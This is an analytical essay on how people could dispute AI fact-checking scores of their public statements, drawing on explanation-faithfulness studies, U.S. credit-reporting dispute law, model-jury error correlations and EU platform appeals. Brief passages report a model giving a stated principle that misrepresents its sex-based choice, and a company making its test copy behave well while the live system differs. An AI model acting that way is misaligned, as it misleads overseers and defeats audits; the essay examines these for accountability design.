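The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other models a question and the first model's answer, and had them predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

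gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones.

But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive a car straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped. A fact-checking model could likewise mark Miller down for citing no source but accept an unsourced claim from someone else. She could discover this only by testing the model or seeing its other verdicts.

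Rastogi tested another kind of reason that a scored person is likely to be given, the complaint that something is missing. About 32 percent of the models' specific complaints named a fact that was already in the profile. In one of three tests, supplying a fact that really was missing changed the choice more often than adding something irrelevant did. The other two tests showed no clear difference. So if a scorer's model reports that it found no source for a claim, Miller should check the file for one before she searches elsewhere.

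Human reasons are incomplete as well. *Judge AI* (2026) had a GPT model decide a legal case that earlier researchers had given to judges and students, with a version of the facts designed to arouse sympathy for one side. No judge or student mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and neither did GPT. That doesn't prove that sympathy influenced any of them, but it would be unreasonable to demand more complete reasons from models than judges give.

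These studies used hints, summaries, film profiles and moral dilemmas, not verdicts on politicians or columnists. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring such faithfulness an "open validation problem", because tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Miller can use a model's reason as a clue about what to check, but the scorer shouldn't treat it as proof of how the model reached the verdict, let alone proof that the verdict is right.

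Readers may not examine an AI's verdict carefully. In two experiments described in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), a chatbot raised readers' trust in a headline by about one point when it correctly called the headline true, and lowered trust by about the same amount when it wrongly called a true headline false.

### Trade secrets and gaming

A scorer may object that revealing how it scores people's statements would help its competitors. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that what-if access can expose proprietary information, but reply that without the evidence it provides, the right to contest may become meaningless. They suggest that an organisation that can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. Huang and Grote add that someone with unlimited access could reconstruct a model from its answers, or infer private information about other people.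 They would therefore limit the number of queries, though a stricter limit also lowers the chance of finding a real error.

The objection is weaker for track-record scores than for loans, because most of what Miller needs is her own public statements and published sources, which are not the scorer's secrets. Truth-bot publishes its models' instructions, but a scorer that did not want to do so could still let her see the file and run tests.

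The other objection is that people will learn to game the system. A loan applicant can rewrite her application once she knows what raises her score. Miller can't change what she said on a podcast in 2024, but she could learn to phrase future claims so vaguely that the software skips them. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a complex system, and that fair-housing testing, in which paired applicants differ only in something like race, has run in the United States since 1968 without the gaming that people feared. But housing testers look for discrimination, and a commentator looking for wording that escapes a check may need far fewer than 50 attempts. A scorer could reduce the risk by limiting Miller's tests to the disputed statement and its context, which would still let her correct the record or change the name.

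A scoring company could also cheat by making its test copy behave well while leaving the live system unchanged, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to log any difference between the test copy and the live system. No regulator checks Miller's scorer, so an outside researcher might have to run the tests.

### What Miller would need to see

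For each verdict that counts against her, the scorer should show her:

- the post, transcript or recording as the scorer saved it, with its date, a link and enough surrounding text to reveal irony or quotation
- the grounds for attributing the words to her
- the claim the software extracted, whether it treated the claim as a fact, a prediction or a promise, and which reading of any vague words it chose
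- the sources the model saw, with their dates, and any source that it found and set aside
- the meaning of the label and the rule for choosing it over the next most lenient one
- the model's version, its written reason, and any notes it made before it reached the verdict
- the results of repeated runs and of at least one other model of similar accuracy
- a limited number of tests with corrected or altered inputs, and a log of the results
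- the effect of the verdict on her score, including the weights, the number of statements in the sample, and the number the scorer dropped
- the model's error rates on accurate and false statements in her field

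## The dispute procedure in credit-reporting law

Since 1971, when the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 took effect, credit bureaus in the United States have had to tell people what is in their files. The Act probably created the oldest system still in use for contesting a file about one's own reputation. It governs consumer reports, which agencies compile for use in decisions such as whether to offer someone credit, insurance or a job. The best-known agencies are the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

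In its findings, published in the U.S. Code (2022), Congress described an elaborate system for investigating people's "character, and general reputation" as well as their credit. Whether the Act covers track-record scores is unsettled, and a suit against the hiring-software company Eightfold raises a similar question about scores for job applicants. The dispute procedure is worth studying either way, because millions of people have used it and regulators have recorded where it fails.

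### The bargain

Agencies got some protection from lawsuits in exchange for duties to be accurate, open their files and correct mistakes. Under the U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers*, a person who learns what is in her file through the Act's disclosures cannot sue the agency over it for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence. The same protection covers the lender that supplied the information and the business that relied on it. It does not cover false information supplied with malice or intent to injure her, and she can still sue over many breaches of the Act.

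Without this protection, every file an agency disclosed could have been evidence for a libel suit, so agencies would have fought to keep their files closed. Most people also need a wrong entry removed more than they need damages. But someone who loses a house because of a careless mistake gives up the ordinary negligence claim and has to rely on the duties in the Act.

### Duties that apply before anyone complains

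The U.S. Code (2023) requires an agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" whenever it prepares a report. This standard is demanding, but it applies to the procedures, so an agency with reasonable procedures can report something false without breaking the rule.

If an agency learns something damaging by interviewing a neighbour, friend or acquaintance, it has to try to confirm it with another source who has independent and direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source.

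Under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, a credit-reporting agency that gives an employer a public record likely to hurt someone's chances of a job, such as an arrest or a lawsuit, must do one of two things. It can tell the person at the time and name the employer, or it can keep "strict procedures" to ensure the record is complete and up to date, so that a report of an indictment also mentions any later dismissal. The notice seems more useful to the applicant, who can call the employer while the job is still open. Neither duty applies when a federal agency obtains the report for a national security investigation and the head of that agency makes a written finding.

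The U.S. Code also requires agencies to leave out most damaging information after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, but sets no limit for criminal convictions. The limits don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Congress set those amounts in 1996, and the exemptions now cover many ordinary mortgages and professional salaries.

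### From a refusal to a correction

Suppose a bank refuses Ruth Miller a mortgage because her credit file contains a car loan that another Ruth Miller stopped paying. The U.S. Code requires the bank to tell her that it relied on a consumer report, which bureau supplied it, and what score it used. The bank must also tell her that she has 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute anything in it.

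When she asks for her file, the bureau must show her everything in it, with the sources, so she can see the car loan and which lender reported it. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, the bureau must also name everyone who obtained a report on her in the past two years for employment, or in the past year for any other purpose.

Her right to see scores is weaker. The bureau can leave them out of the file, though it must sell her a credit score at a reasonable price, along with the range of possible scores and usually no more than four factors that lowered hers. If another company developed the score, a bureau that only distributes it does not have to explain it further or handle a dispute about it. It can tell her whom to contact instead.

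Disputing the car loan is free. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets these deadlines:

| What the bureau must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Tell the lender about the dispute and pass on all relevant information | 5 business days |
| Finish the recheck, which the Act calls a reinvestigation | 30 days |
| Finish it if Miller sends more relevant information during those 30 days | Up to 45 days |
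| Send her the result and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Describe how it checked, if she asks | 15 days after her request |
| Tell her if a deleted entry has returned | 5 business days after its return |

Before Congress rewrote the procedure in 1996, the Act required only that the recheck take place "within a reasonable period of time".

The bureau has to consider all relevant information Miller sends. It can stop investigating if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or that she has provided too little to investigate, but it must then give her its reasons and say what information it needs.

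If the entry is found to be wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must delete or correct it. Miller therefore doesn't have to prove that she never bought the car. If the lender can't show that she did, the bureau should delete the entry. The bureau can restore it later only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate.

If the bureau upholds the entry, Miller can add a short statement to her file. The bureau can limit her to 100 words if it helps her write a clear summary. Any later report that includes the car loan must mark it as disputed and carry her statement or an accurate summary.

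If she wins, she can have the bureau notify anyone she names who received the wrong entry in the past two years for employment, or in the past six months for other purposes. The bank would then learn that the car loan was not hers, but the procedure does not require it to reconsider the mortgage.

### How often the files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission published a study of credit-report accuracy in 2013. With help from a study associate, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own reports, and the researchers encouraged them to dispute any errors that could affect their credit. One in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five got a credit bureau to correct at least one report.

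Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, recalculated the scores. Slightly more than one person in ten saw a change, one in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 saw a change of more than 100. The FTC concluded that 5 percent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance.

The study treated an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report after a dispute. This may overcount errors, because bureaus must also delete true entries that nobody can verify. It may also undercount them, because participants could miss errors and bureaus could wrongly refuse to correct them.

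The bureaus' trade association responded with *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, a PR Newswire release arguing that errors are few and have little effect on people's creditworthiness. That is fair for the typical person, but 5 percent of American consumers is still millions of people. The release also cites a finding that only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of consumers file a dispute. In the FTC study, where participants had somebody sitting with them, one in four found a possible error. The two studies measured different things, but the gap suggests that most people who could dispute something never do.

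The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that handles most complaints about credit reports, received about 6,635,400 complaints of all kinds in 2025 (CFPB 2026). That was more than double the 2024 figure, and about 5.8 million of them concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

These figures don't show that reports have become less accurate. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the agency blamed part of the rise on AI tools that act for consumers and on firms that try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate information. The bureaus have responded with software that rejects batches of complaints with shared phrases, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). But people with real errors also ask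 ChatGPT for help, and a filter for shared wording may reject their complaints along with the bogus ones. A scorer would face the same problem, because AI makes writing a dispute as easy as issuing a verdict.

The CFPB now reminds people to go through the credit bureau's own dispute process before complaining to the government. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, objects that no law requires this and that the change looks like an effort to stifle complaints.

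### Disputes reduced to a code

In January 2025 the CFPB published findings on how Equifax had handled disputes since at least October 2017. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) without admitting or denying the findings. Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB found that it sent most disputes about debts to the lender with one or two numeric codes for the type of complaint. People who filed online had to choose from a short list of descriptions that matched fewer than a quarter of the available codes.

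The lender replied with a two-digit code meaning, in effect, keep, change or delete. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax followed the code without any review, even if the person had sent documents that contradicted the lender. Its staff did not look at most uploaded documents, which broke its own policy. When staff did look, they could reject a letter for showing only part of an account number, and Equifax did not publish its criteria for rejecting documents. So even if Miller had sent proof that the car belonged to someone else, the bureau might have kept the loan on her file because the lender returned the code for "accurate".

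If someone disputed the same item twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed any further dispute to be frivolous unless it contained new information. The bureau had no adequate way to check whether the person was disputing again because of Equifax's own earlier failure. Some letters told people that Equifax had both verified and deleted the same entry. Deleted debts could return when a lender sold them to a new collector, because the software recognized them only if the new entry matched almost exactly. In March 2022, a coding error duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 files.

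Checking each dispute properly would have been expensive. The person who checked Bosse and colleagues' forecasting questions took an average of 13 minutes on each. At that rate, 765,000 disputes a month would take about 166,000 hours, the work of roughly a thousand full-time staff. Disputes differ from forecasting questions, and some would take seconds, but the estimate explains the appeal of a two-digit code. Still, proper checking seems affordable for a company that says it has spent $3 billion on overhauling its technology and security.

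The order requires Equifax to show people the disputed entry, give examples of the evidence it accepts, and keep the full record of each dispute for three years. Equifax must also identify lenders that may not be investigating disputes properly, partly by tracking how often each one confirms disputed entries and how often people have to dispute the same information again.

The CFPB sued Experian over similar practices the same month. In May 2025 the judge let the CFPB pursue claims that Experian had failed to pass on disputes and to investigate them reasonably, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025). But the judge dismissed a separate claim that Experian treated consumers unfairly by merely sending the lender a form and applying the answer, because the CFPB had not shown that this led to inaccurate reports. An entry may be right even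 if nobody checked it, so it is hard to prove that a careless check did harm. Experian denied the allegations in November 2025 and demanded a jury trial, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025).

### The error that no file showed

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to the CFPB, the change put test code into live use, and some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models often depend on how long ago something happened, so if the fixed date was in the past, a payment missed in 2019 would look more recent than it was. The person's score could then fall even though nothing in their file had changed.

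The fault lasted until April 8. Equifax found in its own analysis that the fault had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and the CFPB says 139,000 lost 25 or more. Singhal (2022) reported in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* that the company publicly acknowledged the error that August.

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of about four million people. The plaintiffs' lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Act (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). Equifax denies wrongdoing. The judge gave preliminary approval on August 17, and Kiplinger reports that the final approval hearing is set for January 22, 2027. The fund comes to about $25 a person before legal fees, but only people who file a claim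 will share it, so each will probably get more.

Equifax says that the fault "did not impact any information in consumer credit reports". If so, someone who ordered her file on April 1, 2022 would have found every account, date and payment correct. The server made the mistake when it calculated a score from those entries, and the bureau did not have to include the score in the file. Even if she had bought the score, she could not have recognized the error without knowing what the score should have been. The dispute procedure was no use to her, because she had no wrong entry to dispute.

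The plaintiffs in the class action relied on the duty of accuracy instead. They argued that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The case took four years, and the settlement money won't restore a loan that a bank refused in March 2022.

Equifax worked out how many people it had affected by measuring how far scores had shifted. A company can make that comparison before it puts new code into use. A track-record scorer could likewise rescore a saved set of statements whenever it changes its model, instructions or code. If many people's scores move, someone should find out why.

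A coding error could easily introduce a similar fault. If truth-bot's search period were stuck at March 2026, the system would judge everything Miller said afterwards on outdated evidence. She might notice old sources beside one verdict, but she would probably assume it was a single bad search. The scorer can see that thousands of verdicts have the same fault and correct them all.

### What carries over to statement scores

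The rule on unverifiable entries is a good model for a scorer because it settles who loses when the record is unclear. If Miller's file says that she promised in 2021 to publish a dataset, and nobody can find the post or a saved copy, a rule like the Act's would require the scorer to delete the entry. She could abuse the rule by deleting a post and then disputing the entry based on it, but only if the scorer had not kept a copy.

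A credit bureau can ask the lender whether an entry is right, but a scorer usually has nobody to ask because its own model produced the label. The scorer already holds the evidence and can't blame a supplier, but it is also checking its own work. If it answers Miller's dispute by running the same model on the same file, it will probably get the same label, and the recheck will be about as uninformative as the lender's two-digit code. So the scorer would need a different model or a person to review the file, along with whatever Miller has sent.

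Some entries in a scorer's files come from a supplier, such as a transcription company that misheard a podcast. The scorer could pass the dispute on to the supplier, as a credit bureau does, but it should check the supplier's reply against the recording.

The Act also covers companies that resell reports. A reseller that receives a dispute must decide within five business days whether it caused the mistake. If so, it must fix the mistake within 20 days of receiving the dispute; otherwise, it must send the dispute to the agency that supplied the information. An advertising company that had bought Miller's score could similarly forward her dispute to the company that supplied it, so she wouldn't have to find out where the score came from.

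The procedure is harder to apply to judgments, such as whether a true statistic is misleading, because records often can't settle them the way they normally settle whether someone paid a bill on time. A similar problem arose in an Illinois credit case, in which a woman said that the bureaus kept reporting a debt that included fees her card issuer had already credited back. The bureaus called this a legal disagreement about the card contract. She replied that anyone could find the error with her statements and "simple arithmetic". The judge let the case continue because her claims concerned facts that somebody could check, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

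By that test, Miller can file an ordinary dispute over the other Ruth Miller's posts, or over the sentence that the software separated from "They are wrong". A dispute over whether she was exaggerating in saying that nobody can afford the city is closer to a legal disagreement. The deletion rule doesn't help much either, because nobody can verify a label like "misleading" the way a lender verifies a payment, so a strict reading would remove all such verdicts, including fair ones.

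A short statement by the person affected may work better in these cases than in a credit file. A lender's software may never process the 100 words, but people read the page that shows a commentator's score. If Miller writes that by "soon" she meant within two years, readers can decide whether to believe her. Later copies of the verdict should include the statement too, as the Act requires of credit reports.

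Notifying earlier recipients of a correction is harder when the score is public. Credit bureaus know who bought a report because buyers must identify themselves and certify how they will use it. A scorer with a public website does not know who saw Miller's score last month. It can notify the businesses that buy its data and post a note of the correction on the page for everyone else.

Copying the Act's time limits exactly would inflate scores, because the Act removes old bad news but lets old good news stay. Suppose 20 of Miller's 40 statements are more than seven years old, 14 of them accurate and six false. Deleting only the six false ones would raise her score from 70 to 82 percent. A scorer that uses a time limit should therefore drop the old accurate statements as well.

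## Who decides an appeal, and what appeals change

Suppose Miller disputes the "false" verdict on her remark about the 4,000 homes, the scorer rechecks and upholds it, and she appeals. The scorer could run its own model again, use another company's model, combine the verdicts of several models, give the file to an employee, or send it to an outside body. Each option can catch some mistakes but is likely to miss others.

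### The same model or a different one

Running the same model again takes very little compute, but it catches little besides random errors because copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of identical models on picking the better of two answers. One copy of a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time, three copies voting together 47.5 percent, and five copies 48.2 percent. The copies' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, where 1 would mean they always failed together.

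A rerun is more informative if the scorer changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A scorer could likewise shuffle Miller's sources and ask a person to review the case if the verdict changes. A rerun also makes sense if she has sent new evidence.

A different model might correct a quirk of the one that gave the verdict, but probably less often than one would expect. Suppose both models are right 90 percent of the time, about what the best ones managed with search in Rothermel and colleagues' tests. If their errors were independent, the reviewing model would repeat one in ten of the original model's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the real overlap among nine models from seven families and found an average correlation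 between their errors of 0.39. At that level, the chance that both models are wrong about the same statement is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

so the reviewing model would repeat 45 percent of the mistakes. Of the 30 errors in 300 verdicts on Miller, it would catch 16 or 17. It would also get wrong 16 or 17 verdicts that the original model had right, so when the two disagree, the scorer has no reason to prefer either and needs a person to decide. Kohli's models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for fact-checking.

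Better models may not help with this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

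### A jury of models

Objection compared its panel of five models to a jury. Human juries are useful partly because jurors make different mistakes, and Kohli uses a standard formula to work out how many independent votes a panel of models is really worth:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong. On one dataset, the panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member scored 71.8 percent. On another, the panel scored 77.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2 percent.

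Other researchers have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models were worth about three and a half independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested several mixed juries on seven sets of graded answers, and none reliably beat the best single judge on any set. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a jury of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions.

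The Colombian result suggests that reading what a jury's dissenters found is a better use of the jury than counting votes. If 14 models reject Miller's figure because they found the 2025 revision, and one accepts it because it found the original release, the majority outvotes the only model with the right document. Often the dissenter will have found nothing, since one of 15 models may be right by luck. A jury usually beats its average member, so it is a reasonable choice for a scorer that doesn't know which model is best on housing. A scorer that does know would do as well using that model alone.

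### An employee

A human reviewer can listen to the recording, notice that the author of a post is running for the city council, or get the joke about construction. But the reviewer may simply agree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. A reviewer who can uphold a verdict with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it is in the same position. The scorer could require a paragraph for either decision.

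Not everyone defers to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, or experts working outside their speciality. So Miller would probably do better with a reviewer who knows housing statistics than with a contractor with 200 files to clear by Friday.

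The order in which the reviewer sees things may matter too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's answer if they had to decide before seeing it. An explanation could make them rely on it more, unless checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task. The reviewer should therefore read the post, the sources and Miller's objection, and choose a label, before opening the model's verdict.

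The company that produces the scores still pays the reviewer. An employee reviewing an appeal can fix a misattributed post without embarrassing anyone, but may hesitate to say that the company's rule on audience weights is misleading.

### An outside body

An outside reviewer has no verdicts of its own to defend, and it can hear complaints about the scorer's method. It might still lean towards whoever pays or chooses it. The European Union has tried outside review on a large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, a person who disagrees with a platform's decision to remove or keep a post can complain to the platform or go to a certified out-of-court body. Eleven such bodies exist, all free to users, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. One of the newest, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened on September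 8.

These bodies mostly decide whether a platform applied its own rules, not whether a post is true. But platforms judge enormous numbers of posts, often by machine, and their appeals are the best available evidence of what happens when people challenge such judgments.

### What the platforms' appeals show

In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube removed 5.9 million videos, received 108,779 appeals and reinstated 23,471 videos, according to Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Fewer than 2 percent of the removals led to an appeal, and about a fifth of the appeals succeeded.

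The recent figures are much larger. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers appeals to the platforms and to the outside bodies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on a personal blog, adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the outside bodies, though Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. The largest year-on-year record comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, which published a *Transparency Report* (2026) for the year to March and newer totals in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

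| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms (European Commission) | Two years to February 2026 | 30% of 165 million appeals |
| Platforms (*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*) | July–December 2025 | 39% of 45.3 million, counting partial reversals |
| Outside bodies (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| User Rights (Eder and colleagues) | 2025 | 72% of cases with a full legal review |
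| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | 59% of cases where it could review the content |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025–September 2026 | 74% of cases where it could review the content |

The platforms' own figures are rough. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems with the data from all eight platforms they checked, even after the Commission imposed a common format (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

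These percentages aren't error rates, because people appeal when they think they have a case, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. The rise from 59 to 74 percent doesn't show that platforms got worse, because the mix of disputes also changed. Appeals Centre Europe began taking disputes about scams in December 2025, overturned the platform's decision in 80 percent of the first 45 it reviewed, and by the summer was getting more eligible disputes about scams than about any other subject.

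An error rate can also mislead if it uses the wrong total. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. That total includes all posts, most of which nobody would consider removing. If a platform removed 0.2 percent of posts and a quarter of those removals were mistakes, it could report an error rate of 0.05 percent. Similarly, if three of Miller's 12 "false" verdicts are wrong, the scorer could report that it wrongly marked down 7.5 percent of her 40 statements, but she needs to know that 25 percent of the "false" verdicts were wrong.

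Many appeals are decided without a review of the disputed content. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided 72 percent of its cases by default in the user's favour because the platform hadn't sent the content. From October 2025 to September 2026, it asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. Users who win by default don't learn whether their post broke the rules.

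Winning may not change much either, because the rulings are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that, by User Rights' own calculation, the final outcome matched its ruling almost 90 percent of the time at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

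The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on November 13, 2026, lists the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas. On November 30 the Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify reports of illegal content and appeals within four months, according to CEO Magazine Poland's *Meta to Simplify Facebook and Instagram Scam Reports Under EU DSA* (2026).

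A scorer could avoid the worst of this fairly easily. It already holds Miller's file, so it has no excuse for a default, and it could promise in advance to apply whatever the outside body decides. Appeals could still take too long. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March, so a wrong score could remain in place for longer than an election campaign.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fairer

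Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people value an appeal even if it rarely changes the result. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published a large online experiment on several ways of appealing against social media moderation. None made people think the decision fairer, or the system more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the use of automation and the purpose of moderating content, which reversing one decision would not have addressed.

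In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about loan decisions made by an algorithm, varying whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on dividing things within a group, in which people thought the outcome fairer if they could correct or appeal it. It also cites research showing that people think an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

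The setting may explain the disagreement. Borrowers expect a bank to have a complaints department, whereas many users of a social network already assume it will do what it likes. A columnist who never asked to be scored is probably closer to the social network user. In any case, a scorer shouldn't aim only to make people feel heard, because a polite form that never changes a verdict might achieve that.

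### When only one side appeals

Suppose the model labels 28 of Miller's 40 statements accurate and 12 false, and three labels in each group are wrong. Her true accuracy is (25 + 3) / 40, or 70 percent. Her score is also 70 percent because the errors cancel out.

Miller appeals the three wrong "false" verdicts and wins all three. The three false statements that the model accepted stay on her record as accurate. The scorer has corrected half its mistakes, but her score has risen to 77.5 percent, which is too high. If a rival economist had instead had the three accepted statements corrected and Miller had not appealed, her score would have been too low.

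| Who appeals | Statements marked accurate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28 | 70% |
| Only Miller | 31 | 77.5% |
| Only a rival | 25 | 62.5% |
| Both | 28 | 70% |

One-sided appeals don't always distort a score. If the model is much harsher on housing economists than on other people, Miller's appeals make her score more accurate. But the scorer can't tell from the appeals alone whether they are correcting a score or distorting it, and people with time or staff will gain the most from appealing.

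Random audits can help, because a person checks verdicts whether or not anyone has complained, but they work poorly for a single score. If the scorer checks ten of Miller's 28 accepted statements, it has a 47 percent chance of finding exactly one of the three bad ones, a 25 percent chance of finding none and the same chance of finding two. Finding one and assuming the same rate across all 28 would lower her score to 70.5 percent, which is nearly right. Finding none would leave it at 77.5, and finding two would lower it to 63.5. Checking all 28 would take about six hours, at the 13 minutes per statement that Bosse and colleagues' checker needed.

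Auditing everyone together takes less time than auditing each person separately. Checking 400 accepted verdicts, drawn at random from all the people scored, would take about 87 hours and would estimate the share of wrong ones to within roughly three percentage points. If that share were 3 in 28, the scorer could deduct three statements from Miller's 31, which would return Miller's score to 70 percent. The scorer would also have to audit the rejected verdicts and credit people who had not appealed. Otherwise, those people would lose points for wrongly accepted statements without regaining any for wrongly rejected ones.

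The other remedy is to let third parties challenge scores. European law similarly lets people who report a post dispute a platform's decision to leave it up. Such cases made up 39 percent of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes in the year to March, and it sided with the complainant in 63 percent of those it reviewed. On misinformation, the category closest to a verdict of "false", it did so in only 96 of 310 cases (31 percent). Complainants may be worse at spotting falsehoods than slurs, or the platforms' rules on misinformation may be narrow. Either way, a scorer that accepts third-party challenges should expect to reject many of them. Famous and hated people will also attract far more challengers than obscure ones, so such challenges can't replace random audits.

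### Flooding, hired complaints and attrition

A right to appeal gives people a way to waste a scorer's time. A minister with a press office and 300 scored statements could dispute all 90 that were rated "false", then appeal every refusal. If the scorer refused all 90 disputes, handling the disputes and appeals at 13 minutes each would take 39 hours. A two-person scoring team might drop 30 of the verdicts to end the process, which would raise the minister's score from 70 percent (210 out of 300) to 78 percent (210 out of 270). A freelance reporter with the same record and no staff would stay at 70 percent.

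One way to discourage weak appeals is to charge a fee and refund it to those who win. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game with such a fee, in which the economist Lenka Fiala and the lawyer Martin Husovec found that outside appeals made a platform's decisions more accurate. With a fee of €10, someone with a 90 percent chance of winning would lose €1 on average, and someone with a 20 percent chance would lose €8. The final law made the fee optional. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's appeals body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of platforms that pay for these cases, argue that users choose the bodies that charge them nothing and that the system now rewards quantity.

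A scorer wouldn't face that competition, so it could keep a fee. But Miller never asked for a score, and charging her to correct the scorer's mistake seems wrong. A €10 fee also wouldn't be a burden to a minister. It would be fairer to allow a generous number of free disputes and charge a refundable fee only beyond that.

Another reply is to refuse appeals from people who abuse the system, as the Digital Services Act lets platforms do with repeat offenders. Abuse should be judged by how often someone's disputes fail rather than how many they file. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe a large number of complaints about hate speech and won 84 percent of those the centre could review. A rule against bulk complaints would have excluded one of the more accurate complainants. Even a poor record should be judged carefully. Equifax, for example, presumed that repeated disputes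 were frivolous without checking whether its own earlier failure had caused them.

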